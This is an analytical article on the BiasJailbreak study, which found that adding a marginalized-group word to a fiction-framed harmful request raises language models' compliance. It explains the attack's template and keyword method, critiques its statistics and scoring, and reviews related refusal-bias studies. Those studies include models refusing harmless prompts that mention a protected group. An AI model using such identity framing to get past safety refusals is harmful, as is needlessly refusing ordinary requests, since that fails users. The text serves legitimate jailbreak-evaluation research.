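# BiasJailbreak: how demographic labels in a prompt change whether a language model refuses

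## How BiasJailbreak works

BiasJailbreak is a method for getting chatbots to answer requests they should refuse. It relies on the finding that language models comply with harmful requests more often when the user claims to belong to a marginalized group than to a privileged one. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied 54.7% of the time when the prompt included words such as "poor" or "non-binary" and 41.9% of the time when it included their opposites, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

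Isack Lee and Haebin Seong published the finding in October 2024. Both worked at Theori, a US and South Korean company that, according to The Decoder's *LLMs are easier to jailbreak using keywords from marginalized groups, study finds*, specializes in offensive security, or attacking systems to find their weaknesses. They attribute the difference to the models' safety training and propose BiasDefense, a remedy that only adds text to the prompt. Their main results cover eight models, all from 2024 or earlier and now well behind current ones: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Qwen2, and Microsoft's small Phi-mini.

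### Refusals and ways around them

A large language model learns to write from an enormous body of internet text, including a good deal that no company wants its chatbot to repeat. Developers therefore give the model further training, called safety alignment, so that it declines harmful requests and follows their rules. "Alignment" can also mean the general effort to make AI systems accord with human values, but Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that people who work on language models often mean only that the model does not produce harmful content.

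When a model refuses a request, the user sees a short apology and a statement that it can't help. Models mostly refuse harmful requests that are stated bluntly. Zou and colleagues gave 388 harmful requests to commercial models from 2023 without any jailbreak. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 complied with none.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes jailbreaking as a procedure. The attacker starts with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, transforms it, and sends the result. A human or automatic judge then decides whether the answer fulfills the intent of the original request. The judge has to refer to the original because the transformation may have changed the wording past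 recognition. In BiasJailbreak, the transformation is only one sentence of fiction framing with one descriptive word in it.

Some attacks need access to the inside of the model. Zou and colleagues built the best-known example, a program that searches for a string of characters which, when it follows a harmful request, makes an agreeable answer more probable. To steer the search the program uses the model's gradients, internal numbers that indicate how a small change in the input would shift the output. Only someone with a copy of the model can compute them. Security researchers call such a person a white-box attacker. (The strings often worked on closed commercial models too, but the search itself had to run on open ones.)

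BiasJailbreak is a black-box attack, in which the attacker only sends text and reads the replies. It requires no gradients and no second model to write the prompts. Most of the attacks that Xu and colleagues survey are black-box, and they consider this type the more practical threat because anyone with a chat window can try it and each attempt takes few resources. In their terms, BiasJailbreak most resembles a strategy-based attack, which relies on a human-designed device such as a persona or a pretext. They note that such attacks usually reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect. BiasJailbreak's pattern is especially fixed, since its prompt is a single sentence in which only one word changes.

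### Asking the model for the words

Lee and Seong first ask the target model, the one they intend to attack, to list contrasting pairs of adjectives for privileged and marginalized groups, such as "rich" and "poor". These adjectives become the privileged and marginalized keywords. The researchers don't have to write a list by hand, and the step works on any model that answers questions. Each model produces its own list, and the lists are quite different.

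| Model | Pairs listed | Some of the pairs (marginalized / privileged) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9 | female / male; poor / rich; neurodiverse / neurotypical |
| Phi | 12 | rural / urban; disabled / able-bodied; homeless / socially influential |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | immigrant / native; Muslim / Christian; Spanish / English |
| Qwen2 | 20 | overweight / slim or fit; illiterate / literate; refugees / citizens |
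| GPT-4o | 46 | non-binary / cisgender; non-voter / voter; artisanal / mass-produced |

Llama 2's nine pairs cover race, sex, sexuality, class and neurodiversity. Claude's list includes all nine. GPT-4o's list starts with the same kinds of categories, then adds people who depend on public transport, people without internet access, and finally "crafts-based" and "industrial", which hardly describe a person. Several of Qwen2's entries are plural nouns ("women", "refugees"), although the method calls for adjectives.

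Some of the pairs are not opposites. Llama 2 paired "transgender" with "straight", though the first word concerns gender and the second sexual orientation. It used both "white" and "heterosexual" twice, with "white" as the counterpart of "black" and "Native American", so its nine pairs contain only seven different privileged words. GPT-4o generated the pair "adolescent" and "adult", but a developer might well want a chatbot to treat adolescents and adults differently for reasons unrelated to privilege.

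This makes it harder to compare models. GPT-4o's average and Llama 2's average are taken over different words, so some of the difference between the two models may come from the word lists. Comparisons within one pair on one model are not affected.

### Building the prompt

Lee and Seong then insert each keyword into a one-sentence request template with two slots. One slot holds the keyword, which describes the user, and the other holds the harmful item, which the user asks for as material for a piece of fiction. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so for each harmful item they can send one version from a "poor" user and one from a "rich" user that differ only in that word.

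Lee and Seong use the keyword to vary the speaker identity, the group the user claims to belong to. The request itself may have no connection to any social group. Varying the target identity, the group the requested text is about, would test for a different bias, which is whether the model protects some groups more than others. A model would show that bias if, for example, it wrote insults about rich people more readily than insults about poor people.

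The fictional pretext is an old technique. Xu and colleagues mention role-play among the early tricks that got around the safety rules of widely used models like GPT-3.5. Lee and Seong add a single word that identifies the asker's demographic group.

BiasJailbreak takes its harmful items from two public collections. The main one, from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), contains 100 kinds of misuse in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues checked that no entries were duplicates and that a model could carry out each one in text, because many earlier collections had failed both tests. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, so that researchers can tell whether a model refuses because a request is harmful or because it contains certain words.

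The other collection is AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues assembled to test their own attack. They describe it as 500 harmful instructions, though the public file has 520, on themes including profanity, threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime. Chao and colleagues took 18 of their 100 entries from AdvBench, so tests on the two collections are not fully independent.

### Measuring the difference

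For every keyword Lee and Seong compute a jailbreak success rate, the share of attempts that count as answered:

S(k) = (successful attempts with keyword k) / (all attempts with keyword k)

With the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, one pass with one keyword is 100 attempts, and a single request that goes the other way moves the rate by a full percentage point. For a pair made up of a marginalized keyword m and a privileged keyword p, the gap in percentage points is

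gap = 100 × [S(m) − S(p)]

A positive gap means the model complied more often with the user from the marginalized group. Lee and Seong's equation subtracts in the opposite order, privileged minus marginalized, so computing their reported effect from it would give a negative number, although they discuss the effect as positive.

The gap leaves out the success rate of the baseline prompt, which is the same fiction request without a group keyword. This prompt is already a jailbreak, and results for Llama 2 show how much the fictional framing raises the success rate. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), the unmodified 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 complied with none of the 520 AdvBench instructions when given them directly. Lee and Seong's baseline prompt succeeded 24% of the time with Llama 2. They used a different set of requests for that figure,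 but the baseline still succeeded about 19% of the time on AdvBench, so the difference in requests can't explain much of the increase.

Adding marginalized keywords to the baseline raised Llama 2's average rate from 24.0% to 28.1%, while adding privileged ones lowered it to 19.3%. Slightly more than half of this 8.8-point gap comes from the model refusing more often with privileged keywords.

Lee and Seong present their result as both a security problem and a fairness problem, and the size of the effect in the table depends on which problem is being measured. An attacker can always leave the group word out, so the marginalized keyword helps them only by the rise above the baseline, about four points here. The part of the gap below the baseline doesn't matter for security, but the whole gap matters for unequal treatment.

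### What counts as a success

All of these rates depend on which answers count as successes, and Lee and Seong define success in two ways that do not match. One definition requires only that the answer contain no stock refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The other requires that it contain the harmful content.

Refusal-phrase matching can easily misclassify responses, especially when they are fiction. A model that receives one of these prompts can write a tame story in which a character only alludes to something illegal. Because the story contains no apology, the method counts it as a jailbreak, even though it gives no usable instructions. The method can also miss a jailbreak when a model apologizes in the first line and then supplies what the user asked for.

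The field has no standard definition of a valid jailbreak, as Chao and colleagues noted in 2024. When they compared automatic judges with human experts, a string-matching judge agreed with the experts in only 56% of cases. Zou and colleagues count an attack on AdvBench as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task, and they accept that deciding this may take human judgment. Xu and colleagues ask whether the answer fulfills the original intent. Both standards are closer to Lee and Seong's stricter definition than to their looser one.

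Even a well-judged success rate describes an attack incompletely. Xu and colleagues object that it may not show whether the attack works again on a second run or carries over to another model. Two attacks with the same rate may also exploit different weaknesses and need different defenses. The objection has some force for BiasJailbreak, where the main interest is the difference between two rates, which is often only a few points.

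### Names and versions

Older coverage of the paper can be hard to match with the current text because the names have changed. Lee and Seong first released it in October 2024 as "Do LLMs Have Political Correctness?", and called the attack PCJailbreak and the defense PCDefense. The Decoder reported on it under those names. By January 2025, Lee and Seong had dropped the reference to political correctness and adopted the names BiasJailbreak and BiasDefense. Their latest revision dates from November 2025, and a workshop at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) accepted the paper.

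The attack and the defense have new names but are otherwise the same. At least some of the numbers are also unchanged, including Phi-mini's 43.86% success rate with marginalized keywords. The later text also includes results for individual keywords and the lists that each model produced. One change of wording affects the argument. In a sentence that The Decoder quoted, the original summary attributes the differences to "intentional biases". The later summary uses only "biases" there, although it still calls them "safety-induced" elsewhere.

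The keyword table in the October 2024 version of the paper has its column headings swapped, so the marginalized words appear under the privileged heading and vice versa.

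## How large the differences are and how far they can be trusted

All eight models complied more often when the prompt used marginalized keywords than when it used privileged ones, with the baseline prompt's rate in between. The table gives the success rates Lee and Seong reported on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, in percent, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Baseline | Marginalized | Privileged | Gap |
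|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 54.7 | 41.9 | 12.8 |
| Llama 2 | 24.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4 | 21.0 | 24.9 | 19.0 | 5.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.0 | 24.2 | 18.5 | 5.7 |
| Phi-mini | 41.0 | 43.9 | 38.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen1.5 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 16.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2 | 17.0 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 3.0 |

A marginalized keyword raised the jailbreak success rate on GPT-4o by 8.7 points over the baseline, compared with 1.5 to 4.1 points on the other seven models.

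Lee and Seong also divide the marginalized rate by the privileged rate, and by that measure Llama 3 has the largest bias, at 217%. But this ratio comes from 6.5% against 3.0%, or three to four more answers per 100 requests. Ratios look dramatic when both rates are close to zero. The gap has the opposite weakness, since a model that refuses nearly everything can't have a large one. Odds ratios are a common compromise, and they put GPT-4o and Llama 2 almost level, at about 1.7 and 1.6. So GPT-4o's larger gap may partly reflect how easy it was to jailbreak in the first place. (Llama 3 still comes out highest, at 2.2, but on very few successes.)

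The best-known figures are higher than any in the table. Lee and Seong's summary, which The Decoder quoted, gives differences of 20% between "non-binary" and "cisgender" and 16% between "black" and "white". Each figure comes from a single pair of words on GPT-4o, where the average over all 46 pairs is 12.8 points. With 100 attempts per word, chance typically moves the difference between two words by about seven points. Even if the true gap were 12.8 points for every pair, several measured gaps would probably reach 20.

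The size of the effect also evidently varies with what the user asks for. Llama 2's gap is 8.8 points on JailbreakBench but 2.8 on AdvBench, and neither figure is the true size of the effect. AdvBench has more requests, but many are near-duplicates, so one quirk in how a model handles a certain kind of request can count many times.

### Could the gaps be chance?

Lee and Seong's main results come without error bars, but the decimals allow a rough reconstruction. Llama 2 listed nine pairs, and nine keywords with 100 requests each make 900 trials. Its two rates, 28.11% and 19.33%, match 253 and 174 successes in 900. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by luck if someone repeated the test, is then

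√[0.281 × 0.719 / 900 + 0.193 × 0.807 / 900] ≈ 0.020

or two percentage points. The gap of 8.8 points is more than four times that, which chance would very rarely produce. Qwen2's rates match 138 and 117 successes in 700 trials. Its gap of three points is only about one and a half standard errors, and researchers usually want at least two before they take a difference seriously.

The same calculation works for the other models. The counts below are the smallest that reproduce the published decimals, assuming 100 requests per keyword and the same number of trials on each side.

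| Model | Successes (marginalized / privileged) | Trials per side | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 820 / 628 | 1,500 | 7.1 |
| Llama 2 | 253 / 174 | 900 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 460 / 351 | 1,900 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 199 / 152 | 800 | 2.8 |
| Phi-mini | 307 / 268 | 700 | 2.1 |
| Qwen1.5 | 87 / 67 | 400 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 | 13 / 6 | 200 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2 | 138 / 117 | 700 | 1.5 |

These trial counts are inferences, and larger ones would sometimes fit too. GPT-4o's rates fit 4,600 trials (one pass over all 46 of its pairs) as well as they fit 1,500. But one pass over Qwen2's full published list of 20 pairs, or Phi-mini's list of 12, could not give the published rates, so Lee and Seong probably used shorter lists for those averages.

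The formula also wrongly treats the trials as independent. The test used the same 100 requests with each of Llama 2's nine marginalized keywords. If the model always refuses a certain request, the nine refusals provide little more information than one, so the 900 trials provide less information than 900 independent trials would. But both sides of the comparison use the same requests, so a hard request lowers both rates and its effect on the gap partly cancels out. Comparing the results request by request would show which effect is stronger.

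I doubt that correcting for this would make the gap disappear for GPT-4o, Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. Taken individually, the three weakest results could easily be due to chance, but the fact that all eight gaps are in the same direction is some evidence of a real effect.

### Which words matter

Lee and Seong also tested words individually, in three runs at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). The model was apparently Llama 2, because the group words are exactly those on its list, and the reported 31% for "slow", seven points above the baseline, implies a baseline of 24%, the same as Llama 2's.

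On average, the marginalized words raised the success rate by 4.3 points and the privileged words lowered it by 2.9. Eight adjectives with no obvious connection to social groups, such as "big" and "warm", lowered it by 0.5. The next table lists the group words in Llama 2's pairs, with each word's change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Pair | Marginalized word | Privileged word | Difference |
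|---|---|---|---|
| transgender / straight | +3.0 | −14.3 | 17.3 |
| Native American / white | +9.0 | −7.3 | 16.3 |
| black / white | +2.3 | −7.3 | 9.7 |
| bisexual / heterosexual | +0.7 | −7.0 | 7.7 |
| LGBTQ / heterosexual | 0.0 | −7.0 | 7.0 |
| poor / rich | +7.0 | +2.7 | 4.3 |
| female / male | +4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| neurodiverse / neurotypical | +7.7 | +3.7 | 4.0 |
| working class / middle class | +5.3 | +2.0 | 3.3 |

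The difference is positive in all nine pairs, which is the best evidence here for a general pattern. But the pairs overlap, since "white" and "heterosexual" each appear twice.

The averages hide differences between individual words. "LGBTQ" added nothing to the baseline, so the whole difference in that pair comes from "heterosexual". "Rich" raised the success rate, contrary to the expected effect. Only three privileged words, "straight", "white" and "heterosexual", lowered it, and the other four average 2.1 points above the baseline. On Llama 2, the drop therefore seems limited to words for the majority race and sexual orientation. "Straight" accounts for much of the average drop. Without it, the privileged words lower the rate by 1.0 point instead of 2.9. "Straight" also has ordinary meanings unrelated to sexuality.

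"Slow" raised the rate by seven points, as much as "poor" did. "Slow" may suggest a person with a learning difficulty, in which case it isn't a neutral control, or an arbitrary adjective may sometimes shift the rate this far. If each word counts as one observation, the rate for marginalized words is 4.8 points higher than for random adjectives, about three standard errors. The rate for privileged words is 2.4 points lower than for random adjectives, less than one standard error. This small sample is therefore stronger evidence that marginalized words help an attacker than that privileged words hinder one.

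Lee and Seong give a 95% confidence interval for each word and regard the intervals as a sign that the findings are robust, but some are far too wide to support that. The interval for "middle class" runs from 54.5 points below the baseline to 58.5 points above it. Since the baseline is 24%, the lower end would be a negative success rate, so either the figure is a misprint or the method failed.

BiasJailbreak also lists "neurodiverse" and "neurotypical" among the pairs with significant disparities, but its own intervals contradict this. The interval for "neurodiverse" runs from −16.7 to +32.1 points, and the one for "neurotypical" from −9.3 to +16.6. Both include zero, and the second lies entirely inside the first. The two words differ by four points, with a standard error of roughly 14.

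Other intervals are probably too narrow. If the figure next to each change is a standard error, as the widths suggest, most of these intervals extend about two standard errors each way, which is the usual rule for large samples. With three runs the multiplier should be about 4.3, and then only "Native American", "white" and "heterosexual" clearly differ from the baseline; "poor" no longer does. Because all three runs used the same requests, even the corrected intervals describe only how much the model's answers vary from run to run, not how they would vary with other requests.

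### What the scoring rule gets wrong

All of this assumes the success counts are accurate. But refusal-phrase matching counts tame stories as successes, along with refusals that don't use the phrases it looks for, such as a friendly suggestion that the scene would work better if it focused on the character's family.

Automated judges often make such mistakes. When Chao and colleagues compared them with human experts, the string-matching judge counted 64.2% of the replies the experts had rejected as successes and missed 9.1% of those they had accepted. The best model judge, Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt, wrongly accepted 11.6% of the rejected replies.

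The problem also affects attacks similar to BiasJailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models. The average success rate was 68.3% by keyword matching and 26.8% by a model judge that rates how specific and convincing an answer is. Of the eight attacks, DeepInception is the closest to BiasJailbreak's template because it wraps the request in a science-fiction story. On Llama 2, it succeeded with 24 of 50 requests by keyword matching, 15 by the model judge and none by a classifier trained on human preferences. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't validated their model judge independently, so 15 may not be the correct count either. Still, Lee and Seong's absolute rates are probably too high if they come from phrase matching.

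A judge that is too generous does not necessarily spoil a comparison between two words. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic for a single attempt per request:

measured rate = h × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge correctly labels a share h of real successes and wrongly labels a share f of failures as successes. If h and f are the same for both words, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (h − f). That factor is below one for any imperfect judge, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

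But if the judge's false-positive rate f differs between the words, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose Llama 2 really gave harmful content in 10% of cases for both groups, and the judge recognized 90% of those. With false-positive rates of 11.4% for privileged keywords and 21.2% for marginalized ones, the measured rates would match the published figures of 19.3% and 28.1%. Chouldechova and colleagues make this argument about different models and different attacks, but the same algebra applies to different keywords.

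The false-positive rates could differ that much, because Li, Chen and Saphra found that a user's persona changes how a model words its refusals. The direction of the difference is harder to guess. A model might refuse a "poor" user by gently changing the subject, which phrase matching would count as a successful jailbreak. It might equally apologize more to that user, in which case phrase matching would catch more of the refusals and make the gap look too small.

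A better judge would reduce the problem but not remove it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several judges with human labels. The most accurate, JADES, had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on one collection of replies. On a second collection, which left out refusals and so contained more ambiguous answers, only 64.7% of the successes counted by JailbreakBench's judge were real. Stories that hint at a crime without explaining it are ambiguous in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. For BiasJailbreak, that would mean having people label a sample of replies from each keyword group without seeing the keyword.

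### Adding a keyword to a stronger attack

Lee and Seong also combined their keywords with Adaptive Attacks, an existing method that searches for an effective prompt using the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. On 100 stored attack prompts, the success rate rose from 98% to 100% for Llama 2 and from 95% to 99% for Phi-mini.

Adding the keyword produced two extra successes on one model and four on Phi-mini. The original attack had left room for only two and five, so the test could hardly have shown a large benefit. It also could not reliably show a small one, because if the keyword had no effect and four of Phi-mini's results changed by luck, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. Lee and Seong do not report the same test with privileged keywords or random adjectives, so the extra successes may have nothing to do with social groups. The result does show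 that the keywords can be added to another attack without weakening it.

### Newer models and other prompts

The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published a replication on newer models. Among the closest later studies, *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) instead varies the target identity, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varies the personality that the system prompt gives the model.

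Park and colleagues' results suggest that a small gap might be unstable. They kept each attack fixed and told the model to adopt one of five personality traits. On Llama 2, an instruction to be conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, raised a second's by four points and left a third's unchanged. Lee and Seong's main comparison used only one fiction template, so the effect they measured might likewise grow, vanish or reverse with another.

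Retraining a model could also change the results for individual words. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each of 150 small models trained for the study failed to refuse each prompt in a shared set of jailbreaks. The rates of two models from the same pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) had a correlation of 0.984 across prompts. The correlation fell to 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, for runs on different data. The main results are for models with one billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-4o, and an average over many keywords should be steadier than the result for any one prompt. But the order of the words in Llama 2's table may partly be an accident of one training run, so a second Llama 2 trained on the same text might have reacted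 differently to "straight" or "slow".

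## Whether safety training causes the differences

Lee and Seong call the biases "safety-induced". They believe developers train models to take special care with certain groups, which makes the models more lenient toward users who claim to belong to those groups. They cite a page of OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report as support, but they did not compare any model before and after safety training.

BiasJailbreak also acknowledges in its introduction that the biases could come from the pretraining data or from the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before each conversation. The experiments used each model's default system prompt, so the results can't rule out the system prompt as a cause. The introduction adds that the origin is hard to pinpoint, but the conclusion leaves this caveat out.

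Safety training must play some part, because a model that has only been pretrained seldom refuses anything. It is less clear whether safety training creates the difference between groups or only exposes one that was already there, because either would produce the same gap. People who rate answers during safety training may have rewarded gentler replies to marginalized users. But a model could also have learned from novels and reviews in its pretraining data that a poor writer is more likely than a rich one to write seriously about crime, and so treat the poor writer's request as more innocent.

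Models from five companies complied more often when the prompt used marginalized keywords than when it used privileged ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, complied 33.7% of the time with marginalized keywords and 27.6% with privileged ones. This doesn't show whether safety training causes the gap, because the companies probably use both similar safety training and similar internet text.

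The explanation links two behaviors that other researchers have measured separately. One is protecting a marginalized group from attack, which concerns the target identity. The other is leniency toward a user from that group, which concerns the speaker identity. A model could show either without the other. Lee and Seong blur the distinction in one caption, which describes attacks "directed towards marginalized groups", although their template applies the keyword only to the user.

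### The embedding plots

The paper's only evidence from inside the models consists of three plots. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Lee and Seong plotted these embeddings as points on a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

The BiasJailbreak prompts lie close to harmless prompts in Phi-mini, which complied most often of the three models, and near harmful ones in Llama 3, which complied least often. In Qwen2 they lie some way from both. Lee and Seong conclude that models tend to treat BiasJailbreak prompts as harmless, and that the jailbreak succeeds more often the more similar these prompts are to harmless ones.

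That may be true, but three models would fall in the right order by chance one time in six. The paper gives no measured distances, and each model has its own plot, so closeness in one plot can't be compared with closeness in another.

The plots also lack the comparisons needed to connect them to social groups. The captions list harmless, harmful and BiasJailbreak prompts, but not the baseline prompt. Phi-mini complied with the baseline prompt almost as often as with the marginalized versions, so the request for fiction could explain nearly all of the resemblance to harmless text. The captions don't distinguish marginalized keywords from privileged ones either. A useful plot would show whether the same request moves closer to the harmless prompts when a "poor" user makes it than when a "rich" one does, and whether it already did so before safety training.

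### Attacks on different groups

There is good evidence that models protect some groups more than others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a news report blaming some group for global conflicts, and filled in each template with 41 different groups, one at a time. They sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

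Among religious groups, all three models most often refused attacks on Jews and Muslims. Mexicans were consistently among the three most protected nationalities, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least protected. All three models complied most readily with attacks on heterosexual people. But protection did not simply follow social disadvantage, since the models protected women about as little as men, and Taoists less than any other religious group.

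GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the genders targeted, which fits poorly with this explanation. BiasJailbreak's best-known gap, between "non-binary" and "cisgender" users, comes from the same model, so if leniency toward non-binary users were a by-product of protecting non-binary people from attack, GPT-4o should show that protection too. The comparison is imperfect because Khorramrouz and Levy did not test "cisgender" as a target, and because the models refused most of their requests regardless of group, which leaves less room for a difference. Khorramrouz and Levy did not investigate what causes the pattern.

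In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found less agreement among 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements, many hateful, about social groups, Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful content for 0.20% of the toxic prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims. DeepSeek-R1 7B did worst on prompts about Jews, at 0.59%. Airavata, a small Indian model, produced harmful content for 8.99% of prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group. The models generally protected disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, although disabled people are a marginalized group.

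The same models often refused harmless prompts that mentioned a protected group. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people. In one case, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who had only expressed pride in being Jewish, and warned about discriminatory content. Mentioning the group seems to have made the model stricter. This is a single example, but it suggests that training a model to protect a group can also work against the group's members.

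### Jokes with the speaker and target swapped

The best support for Lee and Seong comes from Kim, Son and colleagues (2026). In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, they asked five models to write jokes told by a member of one group about another, then swapped the groups. They used 33 identities and 80 templates, half friendly and half malicious. The table gives some of the largest differences for each model. Each figure is the refusal rate for jokes by the first group about the second minus the rate for the reverse, in percentage points.

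| Teller / target | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wealthy / poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| able-bodied / physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| straight / gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| male / female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| White / Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

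These figures dwarf BiasJailbreak's, but each swap changes the speaker and the target together. To separate them, Kim and colleagues also sent requests that named only the target. Let R(s→t) be the refusal rate for a joke by s about t, and R(t) the rate when the request doesn't identify the speaker. They define the speaker effect as

E(s→t) = R(s→t) − R(t)

For a privileged group p and a marginalized group m, the difference in the table then splits into two parts:

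R(p→m) − R(m→p) = [R(m) − R(p)] + [E(p→m) − E(m→p)]

The first bracket measures how much more the model protects m than p as a target, and only the second concerns the speaker. Even a difference of 67.5 points could therefore, in principle, come entirely from the model protecting poor people as targets.

The speaker effects are smaller but mostly in the direction that Lee and Seong would expect. Across the pairs tested, specifying a blind speaker lowered refusals by an average of 15.6 points, and specifying a janitor lowered them by 15.4. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 points more often when the speaker was straight, and DeepSeek refused jokes about Hispanic people 16.3 points more often when the speaker was White. With 80 templates, those last two differences amount to only 16 and 13 requests, and they were picked from 605 combinations of model and pair. The averages for blind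 people and janitors are therefore more reliable, but they may include jokes by a group about itself, because the total of 121 pairs matches a design that allows them. A model could treat a blind person's joke about blindness as self-mockery without being more lenient toward blind people in general.

Comedy also has a reason for a speaker effect that doesn't apply to most of BiasJailbreak's requests. Many people think it is worse to mock those with less power than those with more, so the teller's identity changes what a joke means. A writer's income doesn't change how dangerous malware instructions are. Also, in most of the sample templates, the speaker is the character who tells the joke, not the user who asks for it.

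A second experiment suggests a possible source of the speaker effect. Kim and colleagues gave the models finished jokes that mentioned no social group and asked whether the teller meant harm. The models judged the intent malicious 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person, and 21.4% of the time when the roles were reversed. If models are more likely to judge a speaker's intent malicious when the speaker is labeled as privileged, they could also refuse harmful requests from privileged users more often.

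Kim and colleagues included Grok, which they describe as trained with reduced censorship, to help separate the effects of training data and safety training. Grok's refusal gaps were small on everything except race, which suggests that safety training contributes to the gaps, although a model that rarely refuses can't have large ones. But another version of Grok had an average bias of 0.125 when judging the intent of jokes that mentioned no group, compared with 0.100 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 2. So lighter restrictions did not remove the association between privilege and malice. Perhaps models learn this association mainly from ordinary text, and safety training then turns it into unequal refusals. Grok's results can't confirm this, because Grok also had further training after pretraining.

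### When users state who they are

Studies closer to BiasJailbreak's setup, in which the user states an identity and then makes a request, have found the opposite. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each preceded by a short autobiography. They had the model write five autobiographies for each group, and kept only sensitive requests that it refused for some personas and answered for others.

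GPT-3.5 refused requests for forbidden information more often from women than from men, and more often from Asian-Americans than from Black, White or Hispanic users. Lee and Seong report that GPT-3.5 was more lenient with marginalized users. The difference between Black and White personas was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

The gender result is fairly weak evidence. On requests of this kind, refusal rates also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same racial group, so the five invented women may have been refused more often because of some other detail in their biographies. The Asian-American result is statistically much stronger, but it is also based on five biographies.

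GPT-3.5 refused political requests more often when they didn't match the user's politics. It refused conservative requests 76% of the time for liberal personas and 44% for conservative ones, and liberal requests 68% of the time for conservative personas and 40% for liberal ones. It also treated Black, female and younger personas more like liberals, in line with American voting patterns. A marginalized identity could therefore make the model refuse more or less often, depending on the request.

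GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans 5% more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans when they asked for forbidden information. It is unlikely that a developer deliberately trained the model to treat these fans differently. Unless the result reflects quirks in the biographies, some identity effects probably arise from associations that nobody intended, and the effects BiasJailbreak reports could be among them.

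In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that stating an identity could hurt users even when the request was harmless. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia, on subjects such as anarchism and religion, and asked it to complete each in one sentence. In some prompts, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Other prompts stated no identity and gave the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

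| Identity or dialect in the prompt | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 28.9% |
| States that he is White | 20.7% |
| States that he is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| African American Vernacular English, no stated identity | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 4.5% |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 0.8% |

Gemma refused the self-described Black user 8.2 percentage points more often than the self-described White user. Haq and Saldías also describe dialect as a kind of jailbreak, but whether it lowers refusals depends on the comparison. Gemma refused a user who wrote in African American Vernacular English far less often than one who said he was Black, but slightly more often than one who wrote in standard English and said nothing about himself. Only Singlish lowered refusals below that baseline.

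Most of these refusals were also very mild. In 1,705 of the 1,743 cases, Gemma evaded the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt, which is an understandable reply to half a sentence. It refused outright only 38 times. Of those refusals, 15 were for the White user and 7 for the Black user. BiasJailbreak found a difference in the same direction, but these counts are far too small to mean much. The other model in the study, Qwen 3 VL 8B, never refused.

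### Separating the possible causes

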